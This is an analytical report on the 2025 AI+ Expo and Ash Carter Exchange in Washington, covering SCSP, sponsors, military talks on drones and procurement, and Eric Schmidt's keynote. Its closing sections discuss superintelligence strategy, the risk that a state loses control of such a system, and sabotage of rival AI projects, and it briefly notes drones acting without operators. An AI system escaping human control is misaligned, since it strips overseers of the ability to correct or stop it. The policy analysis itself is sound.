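# The 2025 AI+ Expo and Ash Carter Exchange in Washington

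## The organiser, the programme and what changed from 2024

The AI+ Expo is a free public exhibition and conference on artificial intelligence, national security and technological competition, chiefly between the United States and China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit in Arlington, Virginia, organises it. The second edition ran from 2 to 4 June 2025 at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center in Washington, D.C., alongside a smaller defence conference, the Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security (the Exchange). The venue hosted talks by cabinet secretaries and generals, an exhibition floor, a job fair, a hackathon and a drone competition. Most of the public record comes from SCSP, its sponsors and its exhibitors. Independent reporters wrote little about the event as a whole, so the source of each claim matters.

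### Eric Schmidt's nonprofit

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, launched SCSP in October 2021. It grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and other technologies with military uses. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Ylli Bajraktari ran its staff as executive director. The commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business. The commission completed its work with a 756-page final report in March 2021.

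The staff wanted to continue. According to AI Today (2025), a magazine that accompanied the Expo, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger suggested reviving the model of the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, with AI and China as the subject. Kissinger had led that project in the 1950s, bringing together people from business, the military and universities to write reports on American policy. The magazine is a friendly source, but its account matches SCSP's announcement. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) names the Rockefeller project as the inspiration and quotes Kissinger in support.

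SCSP is largely a private continuation of the NSCAI, a federal advisory commission. Its team page lists 23 staff below Bajraktari, and 14 of their biographies include time at the NSCAI. The commission's chief of staff became SCSP's chief operating officer, its general counsel became the legal director, and its communications director now runs communications at SCSP.

SCSP is a private foundation, the American tax category for charities usually funded by one donor or one family. It is a subsidiary of another private foundation, which Goldman (2025) identifies as the Schmidt family's Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Schmidt is SCSP's chair and major funder, according to the same report, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, written for Fortune and the fullest independent account of the event. Sponsors and exhibitors also pay towards the Expo.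 SCSP's 2025 prices were not available for this report, but SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* lists early-bird booths for that year's Expo at $2,200 for a start-up's small stand to $50,500 for 900 square feet.

Bajraktari, the president and chief executive, joined the Department of Defense in 2010, worked on Afghanistan and India, and held several posts under Deputy Secretary Robert Work. He was chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, before joining the NSCAI. Work now sits on SCSP's four-person board of advisers with Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee when Congress set up the commission; Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense; and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser.

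SCSP describes itself as non-partisan, and its advisers have served under presidents of both parties, but it is not neutral about its subject. Its stated mission is to make sure the United States wins a "techno-economic competition" before 2030, and in its invitation to the 2025 Expo it promised to show "America's prime position to win". Bajraktari told Goldman that the event is held in Washington because officials write technology policy there, even though it is not a technology city.

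### Ash Carter and the Exchange

The Exchange is older than the Expo. It is named after Ash Carter, the 25th US Secretary of Defense and a theoretical physicist by training, who spent much of his time in office trying to bring the Pentagon closer to the technology industry. According to SCSP's *The Xchange*, Carter was the first defense secretary in over 20 years to visit Silicon Valley. He also founded the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, and the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory group. In 2016 he brought in Schmidt as the board's first chairman, which gave Schmidt a start in defence policy.

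The first Exchange took place on 9 May 2023. *DAF senior leaders offer dialogue on defense innovation amid strategic competition*, an Air Force account by O'Brien, names Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall and the service's chief of staff, General CQ Brown, among the guests. SCSP and Carter's widow, Stephanie Carter, ran the second alongside the first AI Expo on 7 and 8 May 2024. The third took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 2024, and SCSP's *The Ash Carter Exchange* reports more than 400 attendees and nearly 30 speakers. SCSP counts the June 2025 Exchange as the fourth. A fifth, on autonomous systems, followed in Austin, Texas, that September.

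Carter's name had begun to disappear from the title by then, though the old and new names refer to the same conference. SCSP's press releases from spring 2025 called it "The Exchange: Advancing the Legacy of Innovation and National Security", and the *AI+ Expo* notice from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also used just "The Exchange". But the invitation in SCSP's *The Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation & National Security* kept the full name for June 2025 and still listed Stephanie Carter as co-host. The convention centre's listing, Events DC's *SCSP AI+ Expo*, also used the full name but mentioned only SCSP as host.

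It is much smaller than the Expo, with average attendance across the five Exchanges of a little over 400, according to SCSP. The 2025 programme covered the services and agencies one by one, and most of the sessions SCSP features have "Delivering" in the title: "Delivering the Army of the Future" with Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Randy George, "Delivering Maritime Dominance" with Navy Secretary John Phelan, and "Delivering Defense Innovation" with Doug Beck, who headed the Defense Innovation Unit. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, gave a special address. SCSP's own people were also prominent. Schmidt gave a keynote, and the panel on the future character of war consisted of General Joe Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and two SCSP advisers, Work and Flournoy.

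### Three days in June

Searches found no full copy of the 2025 agenda. SCSP's *2025 AI+Expo* recap has an agenda heading but no timetable, so this outline of the programme relies on the invitation and on accounts from people who took part. The topics advertised in the invitation were energy, cybersecurity, robotics, advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and national security. NewsUSA's *AI Expo 2025 Showcases Emerging Technology* (2025), a promotional article that relies on Bajraktari, reports eight stages plus side rooms.

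The surviving parts of the programme fit the promised themes reasonably well. For energy, Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, talked with Bajraktari on the main stage. For science, ClearanceJobs (2025) highlighted a panel of national laboratory directors and a quick-fire session about AI and biotechnology. Some items fell outside the promised themes. Copyright Alliance's *SCSP AI+ Expo* notice advertised a conversation on the morning of 3 June between its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, and a former head of the US Patent and Trademark Office.

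Talks also took place on the exhibition floor. The Department of Energy had a pavilion for all 17 of its national laboratories, where researchers gave short presentations at set times. A chemistry demonstration by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, had a half-hour slot on the Tuesday, according to the laboratory. The National Science Foundation had a booth, and companies filled much of the rest of the floor.

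The job fair had a careers stage, where speakers such as Deputy Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling discussed AI and work, and next to it a "Talent Marketplace", where employers met candidates and coaches gave advice. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, ran the marketplace and also sponsored the Expo, so its enthusiastic write-up may be biased. A bookstore hosted author talks and signings.

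The drone arena stood in the middle of the floor. NewsUSA's *Get the Scoop on AI Innovation* (2025) bills the contest as the first US military drone competition in Washington, though high-school and college students flew alongside the military teams. It says organisers had also planned a workshop where visitors could learn to assemble a drone and try a simulator.

The hackathon was a separate three-day event in a ground-floor room. SCSP ran it with AGI House, a Bay Area community of AI developers, and planned for more than 300 participants. The two had already run hackathons on AI agents for defence and government. According to SCSP's schedule, on Monday morning the companies behind each challenge explained their problems, and people without a team gave 60-second pitches to find one. Coding continued until Wednesday, when judges went from table to table before choosing finalists.

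Let's Blog!'s *AI Expo Hackathon* (2025), a participant's account, names OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and AGI House as the hackathon's sponsors. The participant's team argued on the first day over which challenge to take. They tried the drone challenge, which had the bigger prize, but found it too hard within hours and switched to OpenAI's. They built a tool to detect human emotions, meant for hostage recovery and for spotting threats, and did not reach the final. Their project is a small example of what a newcomer thought would appeal to the judges.

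### Who paid and who covered it

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, was the lead sponsor in 2024 (SCSP, 2024). The top sponsor in 2025 was Rhombus Power, a much less well-known company that makes software to help national security officials predict events and make decisions. Bajraktari (2025) writes in *AI+ Expo Registration is HERE and We're Announcing the Top Sponsor* that he met its founder a couple of years earlier and that the company demonstrated its product at SCSP's first technology summit. It also exhibited at the 2024 Expo.

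SCSP named 19 sponsors for 2025 across five press releases. SCSP's *Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm, Booz Allen Hamilton and Domino Data Lab Partner* (2025) and a later release together name the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, RTX and Booz Allen Hamilton. SCSP (2025) announced Microsoft and Google alongside the NobleReach Foundation, a nonprofit that steers talent towards public service. Other sponsors include the chipmakers AMD and Qualcomm, and Dakota State University. Microsoft and Dakota State each had a member on the former NSCAI.

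The total was higher than 19, but it is hard to say by how much. In its 2025 recap, SCSP thanks "over 40 organizations", but credits them with making the "first-ever Expo" possible, which was held in 2024. SCSP uses the same sentence for the 2026 sponsors in its *2026 AI+Expo* recap, so the text was evidently copied from one year to the next. Over 40 is a plausible but rough figure for 2025.

SCSP also signed up seven media partners: POLITICO, Punchbowl News, AIScoop, The Cipher Brief, Foreign Policy, Foreign Affairs and Salem Media. In SCSP's *POLITICO, Punchbowl News, AIScoop, Cipher Brief, Foreign Policy, Foreign Affairs* (2025), Bajraktari says such partnerships help to "amplify" the event's conversations, and the executive editor of AIScoop's parent company calls forums like the Expo crucial to American leadership in AI. The partners include several of the outlets most likely to write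 about an AI and defence fair in Washington, and their stake in the event is a reason to give extra weight to reporters from elsewhere, although such partnerships are ordinary at conferences and do not prove that anyone softened their coverage.

### Was it bigger than 2024?

The first edition lasted two days and was called the AI Expo for National Competitiveness. SCSP shortened the name to AI+ Expo in 2025, although many people, including some at SCSP, kept using the long form. The exhibitors were already varied in 2024. SCSP's *Exhibitors from the 2024 AI Expo* lists Palantir, Google and Meta alongside nuclear fusion start-ups, the Internal Revenue Service and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

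The sources differ slightly on attendance. SCSP's *Events* page gives 15,000 for June 2025, and IDC's *SCSP AI+ Expo* note gives approximately 15,000. ClearanceJobs, NewsUSA and ACTION, a cybersecurity research institute that helped staff the National Science Foundation's booth, give slightly more than 15,000. These figures most likely all came from the organiser, because visitors have no way of counting a crowd that size.

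A single source contradicts them. *PNNL Demonstrates AI Innovations at National Competitiveness Expo* (Mitchell-Jones, 2025), an article for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports more than 25,000 participants and does not explain where the figure comes from. It might be the number of registrations, a sum of daily entries that counts someone who came on all three days three times, or a mistake.

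Registrations and attendance are easy to confuse at a free event. For 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported on opening day that more than 11,000 people had registered, and SCSP later put attendance at more than 10,000. No registration figure for 2025 is available to compare with the reported attendance of 15,000. SCSP's latest publicity, issued after a third edition, advertises more than 18,000 *registered* attendees. If that is the best number the organiser can now offer sponsors, attendance of 25,000 in 2025 looks unlikely, and 15,000 is the safer figure as long as its source is kept in mind.

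| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Expo for National Competitiveness | AI+ Expo |
| Days | Two (7–8 May) | Three (2–4 June) |
| Lead sponsor | Palantir | Rhombus Power |
| Sponsors | 29 | Over 40 (rough) |
| Exhibitors | 156 | Exact figure missing; more than 160 according to NewsUSA |
| Speakers | Over 400 | SCSP figure missing; 275 according to ACTION |
| Registrations | More than 11,000 by opening day | Missing |
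| Attendance | More than 10,000 | 15,000 according to SCSP; more than 25,000 according to Mitchell-Jones |

These numbers show that the Expo grew, but less than the publicity suggests. Attendance and the number of days both rose by about half, but the exhibition floor was hardly larger. The speaker count seems to have fallen even though the event was longer, probably because SCSP and ACTION were counting different things.

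SCSP held a third edition in the same building on 7–9 May 2026, again beside the Exchange and with a drone arena, careers stage and bookstore. The hackathon expanded beyond Washington to San Francisco and Boston. The fourth edition, in May 2027, will go back to two days.

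## What military leaders, officials and companies said and showed

On 1 June 2025, the day before the Expo opened, Ukraine used cheap drones to attack several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of miles from the front. *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used satellite images and videos to assess the damage. It found that Ukraine had destroyed or damaged at least 14 aircraft at three bases, 11 of them bombers, and an uncertain number at a fourth. The attack was the main example for military speakers in Washington, and several used it to argue for buying cheaper weapons faster.

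### The armed services

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, were scheduled to speak together on Monday morning. The Department of Defense's *Today in DOD for June 2, 2025* (2025) lists their session under the Exchange, though reporters mostly attributed the military talks to the Expo as a whole. George pointed out how little Ukraine's drones cost compared with the bombers they destroyed. Two days later, Driscoll told the House Armed Services Committee that about 100 drones had caused billions of dollars in damage in an attack that probably cost tens of thousands, according to The Washington Times (2025). By those figures, the damage was more than 10,000 times the cost of the attack, although his cost figure can hardly include planning the operation.

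News of the attack spread online within minutes, and George said armies can no longer hide, so soldiers will have to protect themselves by spreading out and giving off fewer signals. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chiefs eye Ukraine’s surprise drone strike with anxiety* (2025), the fullest account of the session, quotes Driscoll as saying that protecting against such attacks is probably "the challenge of our lifetime".

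General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, asked why his own service should not do what Ukraine had done when it destroyed parked bombers with small drones. He still wanted expensive aircraft to get through strong air defences, but said that not every part of the Air Force needs to be that advanced. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Allvin*, he warns against "breaking the bank on day one of the fight". The Ukrainian example supports him only partly, because someone must first get the drones close to the bombers, which may be much harder against a better-prepared enemy.

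Allvin also spoke about human-machine teaming, which in the Air Force means flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. He argued that the team that makes good decisions faster will put its opponent on the defensive. The Department of Defense's *Service Leaders Talk Emerging Technologies at AI Expo* (2025) adds that the Air Force was experimenting with AI to combine data from different sources, predict when equipment will need repair and help with strategic decisions. It gives no detail about the last use, which is far more consequential than the other two.

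The Marine Corps and the Navy described changes already under way. General Christopher Mahoney, the assistant commandant of the Marine Corps, talked about "force design", the Corps's plan to fight in smaller, scattered units that are harder to detect. These units would have more robots, better sensors and missiles that can hit ships from the shore. He also wanted to keep skilled Marines in the service longer.

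Vice Admiral James Pitts, who sets the Navy's equipment requirements, described a "hybrid fleet" of crewed and uncrewed vessels. The Navy has set up an office to develop robotic systems and bring them into wide use. Pitts also hoped to stop cheap one-way drones with lasers and microwaves, because of the defender's side of the cost problem George described. A navy that fires an expensive missile at every cheap drone will run out of money or missiles first. Pitts acknowledged that the Navy also has cost overruns and maintenance backlogs. On Tuesday Navy Secretary John Phelan said the service was considering new shipyards, Liang (2025) reported in *The INSIDER daily digest*.

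General Chance Saltzman, the Space Force chief, spoke mainly about Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned air and missile defence system for the United States. His service would detect threats from space and quickly pass the data to the people and interceptors that need it. He said much of the research still had to be done, with industry's help. He also wanted to send Space Force staff to work in companies for six months to a year to keep their skills current.

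### Why one drone for 25 years does not work

George's sharpest complaint was that "everybody wants us to buy the same drone for the next 25 years". Most of the other leaders had similar complaints, and this section follows them in the order in which the Pentagon buys things.

A military service starts by writing a requirement, a formal description of what the new equipment must do. It must then get the equipment into the Program Objective Memorandum, the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Equipment that clears both steps becomes a "program of record", with its own funding. Congress provides the money in separate accounts for research, procurement and operations, and the Pentagon normally cannot use money from one account for another purpose. An office that has tested a good drone may therefore have no money to buy it. Once the service buys a drone, it has a strong reason to keep the design,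 because it has already paid for the training, spare parts and production line.

This is tolerable for ships, whose designs change slowly. But in Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense, a drone technology or tactic can go from dominant to obsolete within weeks. Even if a design stayed useful for three months, a five-year plan would span twenty generations of drones, and a service that had committed to the first would own a large stock of drones that the enemy had long since learned to jam or shoot down.

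The speakers proposed several solutions. Allvin wanted aircraft that can take new electronics and software as they appear, so that a large purchase does not lock the Air Force in. George preferred to buy commercial products and adapt them. The Army had already turned a commercial truck into a vehicle for infantry squads and was considering off-the-shelf smart glasses. George also wanted engineers to watch soldiers use their equipment in the field.

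George acknowledged that buying commercial drones is difficult because Chinese companies make a large share of them. American law keeps Chinese parts out of military drones, so the Army cannot simply order the cheapest model. George asked how the Army could manufacture drones with private industry, but the published accounts contain no detailed answer.

Doug Beck of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) used the Exchange to present Project G.I., a $20 million prize competition for drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment that small units can use even when an enemy jams their communications. According to Defense News' *Pentagon prize challenge seeks ready now uncrewed systems* (2025), companies could apply at any time until the end of the year, and those selected would demonstrate their systems with military operators. Depending on the operators' feedback, DIU would then offer prize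 money, a contract for more prototypes or a contract to deliver systems to military units.

Project G.I. was possible because Congress had given Beck's unit $220 million without the usual limits on what it could be used for, so the same money could take a product from idea to first use. Pitts said the Navy wanted more flexible funding too. In September the unit named five winners, according to *DIU names five winners from inaugural Project G.I. prize challenge* (Maher, 2025). They still had to pass a cybersecurity review and a check for Chinese parts and capital. Three and a half months from announcement to winners is fast by Pentagon standards, but $20 million is a tiny part of what the services spend on equipment.

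General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, gave the broadest version of the argument in a keynote of about 15 minutes on Wednesday. He told the audience he had deliberately chosen the event for one of his first public appearances. DefenseScoop's *At AI conference, Gen. Caine calls for connecting with ‘founders and funders’* (2025) reports that he wanted to spread the Defense Innovation Unit's culture throughout the military and make it more willing to accept risk. He also said that the government must become a better buyer, and that he knew this from trying to sell to it.

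Caine had been a partner or adviser at several investment firms before he returned to service, and he spoke to the audience as one of its own. In Breaking Defense's *‘We need your creative, innovative, patriotic, and diabolical minds’* (2025), he recalls that, at least a few years ago, a highly secret room in the Pentagon had a typewriter. Staff used it to write a memorandum for a senior official because nobody could combine information from computer systems with different levels of secrecy.

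The case for faster buying is strong, and good evidence from Ukraine supports it, but it was also what an audience of technology companies and investors wanted to hear. The published accounts contain little about the drawbacks. A service that changes drones every few months has to retrain its operators and replace its spare parts with each change, and it has less time to find out how a new system fails.

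### What the politicians wanted

Energy Secretary Chris Wright discussed how to speed up energy research and permitting. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so quicker permits would help AI companies as well as energy companies. Wright also said AI was "in the sweet spot" of his department and praised the culture of its national laboratories. The source for this praise is the laboratories' own publications, and the laboratories had an interest in publicising it.

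Two Republican senators made the clearest requests. According to Nextgov's *Republican legislators voice support for public funding in AI research* (2025), Todd Young of Indiana said on Tuesday that the country should be doubling public research "right now". The Trump administration was cutting parts of the federal budget at the time, and Young accepted that the government should look critically at which fields it funds. He also backed export controls, which limit the technology that American companies can sell abroad, provided the government can adjust them quickly.

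Mike Rounds of South Dakota spoke the next day and compared the moment to the space race. He wanted "light" regulation that keeps AI development in the United States instead of pushing it to China. That argument depends on stricter American rules driving developers abroad, and Nextgov's account includes no example of a company that left.

Both senators asked companies to tell Congress more. Rounds said lawmakers needed to understand AI better and that industry's feedback was crucial to good rules. Young invited companies to bring problems, ideally with solutions. Congress needs technical advice, but the companies best placed to give it are also the ones Congress would be regulating.

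Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, gave a keynote and promoted his state's data centres. He told Goldman that he wanted to talk to the people who decide where to invest. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice also spoke, according to Goldman and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL showcases latest innovations at AI+ Expo*, but neither quotes her. Sandia Lab News' *Government embraces AI for national security, guided by Sandia expertise* lists Ukraine's ambassador, Oksana Markarova, among the speakers but does not quote her either.

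### What the exhibitors showed

The Department of Energy's pavilion was the largest exhibit. Much of what the national laboratories showed there was science only indirectly linked to war. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory demonstrated a tool that detects defects faster than people can in the thin films electronics makers need, according to Mitchell-Jones. Its chemistry "co-scientist" helps researchers study molecules and turns their plans into instructions for laboratory robots. Sandia, a national security laboratory, showed how engineers can use plain-language commands to prepare computer models of parts for simulation. One of its researchers briefly presented this in front of Wright, and a military representative expressed interest in working on a similar system.

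The laboratories wanted officials to know what they could do. Sandia's Caylin Howard said that elected officials and agencies were turning to the laboratories for advice on AI and national security. Her colleague Anthony Garland, however, had expected more visitors in the Energy Department's area, and thought people did not understand what the department does, "especially for AI". He also remarked that "everything was about competition with China". ACTION (2025) describes how the National Science Foundation used its booth to present the 27 AI research institutes and a programme for start-ups.

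OpenAI was promoting o3, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. The company had just installed it on a secure government supercomputer at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI staff had carried the model's weights there by hand on encrypted hard drives. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The story was good publicity for a company that wanted the government to trust it with secret work, but it didn't show how well o3 did at the laboratory's problems.

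Tesla demonstrated its self-driving technology shortly before it launched its first robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. At the time, its chief executive, Elon Musk, was pressing lawmakers on the rules for autonomous vehicles. Goldman calls this "soft lobbying", which seems fair because a demonstration in Washington lets officials see a product before they decide how to regulate it. She does not report that Tesla asked anyone for anything at the Expo.

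The United States National Drone Association organised the military drone contest, with teams from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. In the race, pilots wore goggles that showed the view from a camera on the drone's nose, and steered at high speed around an enclosed course. The organisers supplied all the drones so that better equipment would not decide the result.

In the Army's first account of its drone team, *U.S. Army Drone Team Competes in Drone Competition*, Hamilton (2025) cites a colonel who describes a group of elite operators. Two months later, in *Army Drone Team taking shape, and second place*, Hamilton (2025) reported that the soldiers and civilians had come to watch, found that the other services had teams, and formed one on the spot. They had practised a little on a simulator and came second among the services, ahead of the Navy and the Air Force. The Army now hopes that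 a permanent team will attract recruits and show manufacturers what to improve.

The first account also mentions a match in which teams try out combat tactics. The second describes that kind of event as the team's next competition, so it may not have taken place in Washington. The race tested human pilots, and AI did not fly any of the drones. In 2026, the organisers had people compete against AI pilots, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Drone Arena Returns, Reimagined*.

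Some of the leaders who gave talks also toured the exhibition floor. A photograph by Romonoyske-Bean (2025) shows Caine on Wednesday with the Marine Corps Attack Drone Team and its Archer drone, made by the company Neros. *AI+ Expo 2025* (Romonoyske-Bean, 2025) shows Phelan with the same team on Monday, the day before his talk on shipyards, and another of Romonoyske-Bean's pictures from Monday shows Beck there. Neros was later among the five winners of Beck's competition, but Marine evaluators chose the winning drones, and a photograph with a product is not an endorsement of it. Exhibitors did not have to share the organiser's outlook either; the International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, had a booth.

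### Reliability and human control

The service chiefs said much more about getting AI and drones quickly than about whether the technology works reliably. The accounts of their talks include no error rates, testing standards or rules about who must approve an attack. Journalists and press officers chose what to quote, so the speakers may have covered more. Still, even the Pentagon's own account does not mention safeguards, though it would have been a natural place to do so.

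Caine came closest among the chiefs to addressing reliability when he said that soldiers in the field need resilient technology and a backup for everything. His example was a power failure, but a system with reliable power and a spare can still pick the wrong target.

Project G.I. raises the question of control more directly, because the Defense Innovation Unit wanted systems that improve how small units "sense, decide and strike" without constant communication. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, the drone has to abort, use another connection such as a cable, or continue without an operator, in which case nobody can call off the attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine does not report that Beck discussed which decisions a drone may make without an operator.

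Amir Sadovnik of Oak Ridge National Laboratory demonstrated ways to defend AI models against adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately feeds a model misleading input. He said afterwards that the Expo had focused a lot on using AI for national security and less on the security of the models themselves.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), made the most specific remarks on human control. The agency analyses satellite and drone images, and has far more than its staff can look at. Whitworth said on Tuesday that it now sends out some intelligence that no human has touched, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president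 to know this so that they could ask more questions.

He also called for "humility" from both people and machines. He said people should accept help with the large volume of data, but a human "may" need to check the model's work in targeting, warnings of attack and the safety of navigation. That principle is sensible, but it is a weak commitment because "may" leaves open who decides and when. The label is useful because it lets a commander know that a machine did the work, but the details Whitworth gave do not include how often the machine is wrong. The NGA would not release the label's full text.

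## Eric Schmidt's keynote and the race to superintelligence

In his keynote, Schmidt, SCSP's chair, described a war that could start because one country was about to win the AI race. Protesters chanted outside while he spoke. The service chiefs, by contrast, talked mostly about equipment they hoped to buy soon.

No transcript of the talk appears to be public, and Goldman gives the fullest account. Two weaker sources add a few details. *Expert Explains AI’s Defensive Advantage*, a promotional NewsUSA feature in the Tallassee Tribune, describes the session as a fireside chat on "Delivering the AI Advantage", but it was evidently the same talk, because the feature has the same quotation about drones as Goldman's article. An unsigned summary in Legal Tech Monitor (2025), which paraphrases Schmidt in dramatic language, says he also warned that the United States would need nearly a hundred new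 nuclear plants to meet projected electricity demand.

### Six months behind

In Schmidt's scenario, which he had also presented in a TED talk the month before, a rival is about six months behind the United States in AI. That gap would be fairly stable in most kinds of competition, but once AI reaches a certain level, progress speeds up so sharply that the rival can never catch up. The rival would therefore have to consider bombing American data centres before the lead becomes permanent.

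The acceleration would come from AI that does AI research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help and each generation does the work faster than the last. Dan Hendrycks, who has written about this danger with Schmidt, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit where Adam Khoja also works.

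A hypothetical example shows why acceleration matters. Suppose a single number could measure a country's AI capability, and a rival always reaches the leader's level six months later. If growth is steady, the leader's capability doubles every six months. If growth accelerates, it doubles in the first six months, quadruples in the second, grows eightfold in the third, and grows sixteenfold in the fourth.

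| Month | Steady: leader and rival | Leader's advantage | Accelerating: leader and rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 1 | 2 times | 2 and 1 | 2 times |
| 12 | 4 and 2 | 2 times | 8 and 2 | 4 times |
| 18 | 8 and 4 | 2 times | 64 and 8 | 8 times |
| 24 | 16 and 8 | 2 times | 1,024 and 64 | 16 times |

The rival is six months behind in every row. With steady doubling, it always has half the leader's capability, but with acceleration it has only a sixteenth after two years. These numbers are only illustrative, since real progress might speed up much less or run into limits.

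Even in the accelerating case, though, the lead is not permanent, because the rival reaches 1,024 in month 30. To stay ahead, the leader has to use its advantage. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country far enough ahead could interfere with its rival's AI development and build up an economic and then a military advantage. Schmidt's scenario, at least in Goldman's account, skips this step, which matters because a rival that expected to be weaker for only six months would have much less reason to start a war.

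### How far behind is China now?

A common estimate in 2025 was that China was six months behind the United States in AI. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses about the same figure.

Most newer estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The gap between the two types roughly tracks the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But it also depends on which companies choose to release their weights.

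*How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates how many months earlier a closed model reached an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability. This gap was almost ten months for China's DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

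*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag.

Three or four months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between publicly available models. But Schmidt's scenario is about a country's most powerful systems, which companies may not release. None of these comparisons covers unreleased models, so the gap that would frighten a rival government could be considerably larger.

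A shorter lag would make the scenario less dangerous but would not remove the problem. In the accelerating example, if growth were steady within each half-year, a rival only three months behind would be at a fourfold disadvantage after two years instead of a sixteenfold one.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Schmidt has proposed a form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to deal with this danger. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper published that March, three months before the Expo. The paper states that "we introduce the concept". Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Goldman mistakenly writes that Schmidt introduced MAIM in *The Age of AI*, his 2021 book with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher.

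*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds it will either keep control of it, which threatens its rivals, or lose control, which threatens everyone. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases. If each state expects the others to sabotage any attempt at dominance, it may decide not to try.

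The sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert operations and cyberattacks that spoil a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to physical attacks on data centres. Delaney's longer list, based partly on his own ideas, includes hired criminals who cut cables, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and even nuclear explosions that destroy electronics across a continent. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme methods.

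MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that states build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. It also recommends that states discuss which projects they would consider intolerable and let others verify what they are doing.

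The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, and developers would protect model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. It includes making chips at home, so that an invasion of Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

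Most of the Expo was about competitiveness, and its publicity about America's position "to win" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the strategy. Under MAIM, a country can compete but should expect an attack if it is about to win decisively. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that the paper warned against an all-or-nothing battle for dominance, and contrasted this with Energy Secretary Chris Wright's remark that the United States was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". Wright was one of the Expo's main speakers three months later.

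*Superintelligence Strategy* is not entirely clear about whether MAIM is a prediction or a proposal. Its abstract states that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", but its question-and-answer section calls MAIM a dynamic that "may soon exist". According to the same section, the paper does not advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who apparently worked on the paper, concedes that this point could have been clearer. The commenter thinks that large AI projects are already easy to sabotage and that states should work to keep them that way.

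### Would the threat work?

A state can deter a rival's project only if it can detect that project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies would watch chips and data centres but could easily miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed far less computing infrastructure than American models, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. Arnold also describes a possible false alarm, in which China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud-computing programme and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. If each side fears such a mistake by the other, both have a reason to strike first.

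Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most AI companies' security is weak enough for a well-equipped state to access their information, and that a recursion would probably take months or years, giving rivals time to act. This answers part of the objection, but the reply depends on security staying weak, and a company that expected foreign spies would have good reason to strengthen its security.

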